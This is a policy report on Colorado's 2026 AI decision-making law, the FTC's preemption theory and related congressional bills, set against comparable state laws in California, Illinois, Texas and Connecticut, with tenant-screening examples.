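1. AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give users accurate answers and do what users ask.
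2. A company that secretly steers its system toward a different goal therefore misleads its users.
3. Trying to comply with a state law does not excuse the deception.
4. If a state law requires the deception, it conflicts with Section 5, and the federal law prevails.

Suppose a company sells a tenant-screening score as the most accurate available forecast of who will pay the rent. Worried about discrimination suits in Colorado, it changes the formula to raise the scores of applicants who receive disability benefits. Its own tests show that the new scores predict payment less well, but it still advertises them as the most accurate available. Under the FTC's theory, the company has deceived the landlords who buy the score. An accidental software error would not be deceptive in itself, because the commission distinguishes mistakes caused by the limits of the technology from deliberate steering.

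The case against this company is plausible, but it depends on the advertisement rather than the new formula. The FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by truthfully disclosing its system's aims, prominently enough to change what people expect. A sentence deep in the terms of service may not be enough. The company could therefore obey both laws by changing its formula and telling landlords, unless Colorado prohibited the disclosure.

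### Does the theory fit the 2026 Act?

Colorado does not prohibit that disclosure, and the 2026 Act requires some of it. A developer's notices about limitations and updates need not describe every goal behind a formula, so they might not satisfy the FTC, but the developer is free to add that information.

The Act also does not require anyone to change an output. Correcting a mistaken eviction record would make the next score more accurate, and a human review can change the landlord's decision without changing the score.

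The FTC's best argument concerns liability. Arnold & Porter explains that the commission objects to the revised law because it might make AI companies pay for discrimination that results from how customers use their products. A developer that fears being sued for this might quietly adjust its system.

That fear is weak evidence of a conflict. The 2026 Act's liability rules apply only to discrimination that other Colorado law already prohibits, and federal law creates similar pressure. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act prohibits some hiring practices that put a protected group at an unjustified disadvantage, even if the employer did not intend it. If the risk of a discrimination suit amounted to an order to deceive, the FTC Act would conflict with federal civil rights law too.

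Some of the strongest criticism came from the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which favors uniform national AI policy. ICLE told the FTC that it knew of no state AI law that makes it impossible to also comply with Section 5. The FTC had cited a Supreme Court decision about natural gas, a field in which Congress had created a comprehensive federal system. ICLE replied that consumer protection has no such system. States have long had their own consumer laws alongside the FTC Act, and courts generally presume that Congress did not mean to displace them.

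Arnold & Porter suggest the commission could also argue that laws like Colorado's obstruct the purpose of Section 5 by making hidden changes more likely. This is easier to allege than a direct conflict, because the state law would not have to require deception. But the commission would have to persuade a court that the possibility of some companies making such changes is enough to override a state law whose main requirement is disclosure.

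The First Amendment could limit the FTC too. ICLE argues that companies make protected editorial choices when they select training data and decide how a model should answer. xAI makes much the same argument against Colorado. If courts accept the argument, the federal government will also have trouble punishing a developer for answers it considers slanted. The FTC could still pursue false advertising, which has far less protection.

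ICLE also argues that users can hardly expect perfect accuracy when providers warn them about errors, as OpenAI does when it states that accuracy "will never reach 100%." This only partly answers the commission, because a warning about mistakes does not disclose that a chatbot's developer is deliberately pursuing a goal users did not choose.

Other groups objected to the FTC's role. EPIC (2026) wrote that companies do not deceive anyone by following state AI laws and that the agency has no authority to preempt those laws. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) argued that the statement went beyond Section 5. Months before the draft appeared, TechFreedom (2026) had noted that the commission's earlier policy statements summarized settled law. The FTC's AI cases had apparently produced no decisions on the merits, so a statement about AI could only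 be guidance.

A final version would therefore not stop Colorado's attorney general from enforcing the 2026 Act once the April court order allows it. A company sued under the Act could raise the FTC's theory as a defense, and the judge would decide whether the two laws conflict. The statement could have more effect outside court. A developer unsure whether the state or federal government posed the greater legal risk might leave a biased formula unchanged or disclose more about how the formula works.

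### Bills in Congress

On March 20, 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard." The December order had ruled out recommending that Congress preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety or on a state's own use of AI. The exception for a state's own use could protect the parts of the 2026 Act that apply to state agencies deciding who gets public benefits, but it would not cover private employers, lenders or landlords.

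Congress has considered three main proposals since 2025:

| Proposal | State laws it would block | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium in the 2025 budget bill | Most laws regulating AI or automated decision systems, for ten years in the House version | House passed the bill 215–214 on May 22, 2025; Senate removed a revised moratorium 99–1 on July 1, 2025 |
| Great American AI Act | Laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, for three years | Discussion draft released June 4, 2026 |
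| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | New duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic risks | Introduced in 2026 and sent to House committees |

The House version of the moratorium would probably have blocked most of a law like the 2026 Act, because it expressly covered automated decision systems. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans were again seeking support for preemption in November 2025. Congress had not passed it when Trump signed his order the next month.

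Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote both 2026 proposals. The phrase "specifically regulating the development" comes from section 121 of their June draft, as quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. A landlord who sends an explanation is not developing a model, so that section would not affect her duties. Its effect on the screening company's duties is less certain. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concludes that the draft could preempt several state laws that impose obligations on developers. A company might argue that Colorado regulates development when it requires a description of training data, and Colorado could answer that it regulates what a seller tells its customers about a finished product.

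The FRONTIER Act is narrower and concerns the largest developers and most advanced models. Its preemption clause is tied to catastrophic risk from frontier AI, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). Within that subject, states could not add their own duties on transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill would preserve generally applicable laws and state rules for deployers and users. It would therefore leave nearly all of the 2026 Act in place, because uses such as tenant scoring are far from catastrophic risk.

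On November 19, Trahan called for "floor preemption," which would let states keep laws that are more protective than the federal one. That would give states more freedom than the bill's current wording does, but Congress would still have to decide who judges whether a state law is more protective.

In mid-September, St. George (2026) reported in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation was expected soon. Democrats won control of the next House in November. The new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, two days after Colorado's law takes effect. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

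## How does Colorado's law fit with other states' AI laws?

A company that scores applicants in several states has to follow each state's law. California's rules on automated decisions most closely match the 2026 Act, and companies must comply with both from January 1, 2027. Illinois, Texas and Connecticut have taken narrower approaches. California and New York also have AI safety laws, but these cover a different subject.

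### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency adopted its rules on July 24, 2025, according to its *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology*. The agency's *California Consumer Privacy Act Regulations* (2026) uses the abbreviation ADMT, as Colorado's law does, but defines it more narrowly.

California's rules apply only to businesses that meet one of three tests, which Zweifel-Keegan lists: about $28 million in annual revenue, personal information on at least 100,000 consumers or households a year, or more than half of revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Government bodies and many nonprofits are exempt. Colorado's 2026 Act has no size test, so it covers a landlord with one vacant apartment, who would probably have no duties under California's rules.

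In California, software is ADMT only if it replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business uses the output to decide without human involvement. A person's involvement counts only if she knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. A manager who approves whatever the software recommends would not meet that standard. Careful human review can therefore take a tool outside California's rules, while in Colorado it is only evidence that the software did not materially influence the decision.

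Colorado and California both cover education, employment, housing, lending and health care, but only Colorado covers insurance, essential government services and public benefits. California includes independent contractors, whom Colorado leaves out, and defines housing broadly enough to include temporary places to sleep. California's rules cover only decisions that result in the "provision or denial" of something in a covered category, so they would be harder to apply to a prohibitively large security deposit, which Colorado's law can cover.

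California gives people a right to opt out of the software, and the 2026 Act does not. A California business can avoid offering the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. DLA Piper (2026) describes Colorado's appeal rights as broader because a business there cannot offer an opt-out in place of human review.

California employers don't have to offer an opt-out or an appeal if their hiring tool only assesses how well someone would do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A retailer that rejects 4,950 trainee applicants without opening their applications might owe none of them a review in California, while in Colorado each could ask for one. But the California retailer would want evidence that its tool does not discriminate, in case the agency questioned whether the exception applied, and Colorado's 2026 Act gives employers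 no comparable reason to test.

### Risk assessments

California also requires something close to the impact assessment that Colorado dropped. Before a business uses ADMT for a significant decision, it must weigh the risks to people's privacy against the benefits. It must also record the tool's logic, the limits of that logic and how the business will use the output. It must review the assessment every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. Businesses that were already using such tools when the rules took effect in January 2026 have until December 31, 2027 to complete their first assessment.

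An executive must then attest to the agency, under penalty of perjury, that the business did the assessments. The first filings are due by April 1, 2028. The agency or the state attorney general can demand the full reports at any time, and the business has 30 days to hand them over.

California's assessments are weaker on bias than Colorado's would have been. California only lists unlawful discrimination among the harms that a business "may consider," so a company could complete an assessment about data security without ever comparing results for disabled applicants with everyone else's.

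The law firm ZwillGen describes what remains of Colorado's law as a transparency regime with consumer rights "in the vein of" California's. That description fits the notices and appeals but leaves out assessments, where California now requires more of large companies than Colorado does.

California's rules require a business that supplies automated decision-making technology trained on personal information to give its customers the facts they need for their own risk assessments. This is a limited counterpart to Colorado's developer duties, although DLA Piper writes that California has none.

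### One tenant score in Denver and Sacramento

Suppose a property company with $40 million in annual revenue rents apartments in both cities and uses the same tenant-screening score. In each city, 60 people apply for an apartment and the manager opens only the ten highest-scoring files. Both sets of rules cover the 50 people whose files nobody read.

| Stage | Sacramento | Denver |
|---|---|---|
| Before using the score | Risk assessment | Nothing |
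| When someone applies | Notice of the purpose, how the score works, the data that affects it, and how to opt out or appeal | Short notice, which can be a link beside the form |
| If the applicant does not want a score | Opt-out, unless the company offers a human appeal | No right under the 2026 Act |
| After a rejection | No letter under these rules | Letter within 30 days describing the score's role |
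| If the applicant asks for details | The tool's logic, his own score and how the company used it | The tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data |
| Human review | Only if the company chose appeals over opt-outs | To the extent commercially reasonable |

A rental applicant whose file contains another tenant's eviction would probably find the mistake more easily in Colorado, because a letter would tell him that he can see and correct his data. In California he would have to ask, but his statutory right to information would be stronger because it includes his own score. In Colorado, the requirement to disclose the score comes from the attorney general's draft rules. California's right also covers applicants who got the apartment, because it does not depend on an adverse outcome. Morrison Foerster considers this the main structural difference between the two systems.

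If he opts out before the company scores him, it is not allowed to score him. If he opts out afterward, the company has up to 15 business days to stop using the software on his data, and it may lease the apartment to someone else in that time.

Suppose the managers read all 60 files alongside the scores, understand what the scores mean and can choose anyone. In Sacramento, the score is no longer ADMT, and the company owes no notice, opt-out or appeal under California's rules. In Denver, the attorney general's presumption would still apply, and the company would have to send letters unless it could rebut that presumption.

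### Other approaches

Illinois's House Bill 3773 makes it a civil rights violation for employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or to use ZIP codes as a proxy for one. An employer whose software ranks applicants lower because they live in mostly Black neighborhoods would violate the law even if it didn't intend to discriminate. Employers must also disclose that they are using AI, but the law's main rule concerns the result of the decision, while Colorado's new duties concern what people learn about it. The Illinois law does not apply to landlords or lenders.

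By contrast, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to unlawfully discriminate, and specifies that a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show intent. A landlord does not break that law by using a tenant-screening tool that lowers applicants' scores for receiving disability benefits, if nobody meant to exclude disabled people. A rejected applicant would have to rely on older housing law, and the Texas act does not require the landlord to give her an explanation that might lead her to it.

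Connecticut's Senate Bill 5, which Governor Ned Lamont signed in late May 2026, most resembles Colorado's law in its treatment of hiring. According to the CHRO Association's *Connecticut's New AI Law Puts Employers on Notice*, employers must disclose automated technology that is a "substantial factor" in decisions such as hiring, firing and promotion. Holland & Knight (2026) note that the employment rules require no risk assessments and do not mention algorithmic discrimination. Proskauer's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Law* calls the law narrower than Colorado's.

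Connecticut's law includes one incentive that Colorado's lacks. In a discrimination case, a court may consider evidence that the employer tested for bias, according to Workforce Bulletin's *Connecticut Joins Growing Number of States Regulating Workplace AI*. As in Colorado, only the attorney general can enforce the notice rules. He must give employers a chance to correct violations until the end of 2027, but the notices don't begin until October 1, 2027 (Djuric, 2026, *Connecticut*), so employers will have that protection for only the first three months.

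California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act regulate the companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to report serious safety incidents. California generally allows 15 days for a report, and New York allows 72 hours. A company that sells tenant scores has no duties under either law unless it also builds these advanced models. A developer can comply with both laws and still supply a model that a landlord uses unfairly.

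| Law | Main subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2026 Act | Decisions about people in seven domains | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California's ADMT rules | Decisions made without human involvement | In force; ADMT duties begin January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois House Bill 3773 | Discrimination in employment | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| Texas's AI governance act | Intentional misuse | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
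| Connecticut's Senate Bill 5 | Hiring, AI companions, frontier models and other uses | First parts began October 1, 2026; hiring notices begin October 1, 2027 |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Catastrophic risks of frontier models | In effect since January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Catastrophic risks of frontier models | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

### Did Colorado's retreat change other states' choices?

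Most states that considered a law like the 2024 Act had dropped or narrowed their proposals before Colorado repealed the Act. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill on high-risk AI, House Bill 2094, but Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025. In Texas, Representative Giovanni Capriglione proposed duties of reasonable care and impact assessments, but in March 2025 he replaced them with the narrower bill that became law. Connecticut's Senate passed a broad AI bill in 2025, but the House never voted on it.

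California narrowed its rules in the same period. CPPA's *Draft Initial Statement of Reasons* (2024) would have covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decisions, a standard much closer to Colorado's test. Business groups objected to later drafts also. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, argued that the rules conflicted with existing statutory rights and exemptions. StateScoop reported that Governor Gavin Newsom and industry groups urged the agency not to overregulate, and that the agency removed every reference to "artificial intelligence."

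None of these decisions could have resulted from the repeal in May 2026. Colorado's earlier troubles with the 2024 Act may have influenced them, but similar lobbying in each state explains them equally well. DLA Piper describes the repeal as following a national trend toward narrower laws, and the dates fit that order. According to ZwillGen, no other state has gone as far as the 2024 Act in requiring companies to govern their AI systems.

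Connecticut's 2026 law is the most plausible case of Colorado influencing another state. Colorado's work group published its draft in March, while Connecticut's legislature was in session. The two laws also share wording. Connecticut's law covers technology that "processes personal data and uses computation," according to Ropes & Gray's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law Covering Employment, Healthcare and Online Safety* (2026). The same words appear in Colorado's Act, as published by the Colorado General Assembly.

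The shared wording is evidence of a common source, but it does not show who copied whom. California's definition, which is older than both, is almost identical at that point. State senators Robert Rodriguez and James Maroney had worked on matching bills since 2024. Connecticut's legislature had to adjourn in early May, before Colorado's final vote, so its members could have followed Colorado's draft but not its repeal.

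### Do differing laws cost companies more?

The CHRO Association, which represents human resources executives, calls the state laws an "increasingly inconsistent" patchwork, and Proskauer also describes a patchwork, but neither estimates the cost. The surveys and job forecasts from the Colorado debate do not separate the cost of having any AI law from the extra cost of having several different ones. California's agency published an economic impact statement, but it covers a package that also includes cybersecurity audits and insurance rules. Even an accurate total would not show how much a company saves when two states' rules match.

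Judging by their texts, Colorado's and California's rules require much of the same work. A property company operating in Denver and Sacramento could use California's longer notice in both cities if it added Colorado's instructions for getting more information. It could also train one team to handle appeals in Sacramento and reviews in Denver if the team met the stricter standard on each point. California accepts a risk assessment that a business wrote for another state's law if the business adds whatever is missing. A screening company could give its customers a single file with Colorado's developer documents and the facts for California's assessments.

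The company would still need a lawyer to work out which tools each state covers, and the records that prove human involvement in California may not rebut the presumption in Colorado. A single program also cannot settle whether a score discriminates under Illinois or Texas law, because that depends on effects in Illinois and intent in Texas. The comparison may also change. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) reports that Newsom had until September 30, 2026 to sign or veto another round of AI and privacy bills.

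The extra cost is probably hardest on mid-sized companies that operate in many states without a large legal department. They could limit it by following the strictest rule everywhere, but then they would be sending rejected tenants in Texas explanations that Texas does not require. A landlord who rents only in Denver has only the costs of Colorado's law, which a uniform national law with the same duties would not reduce.
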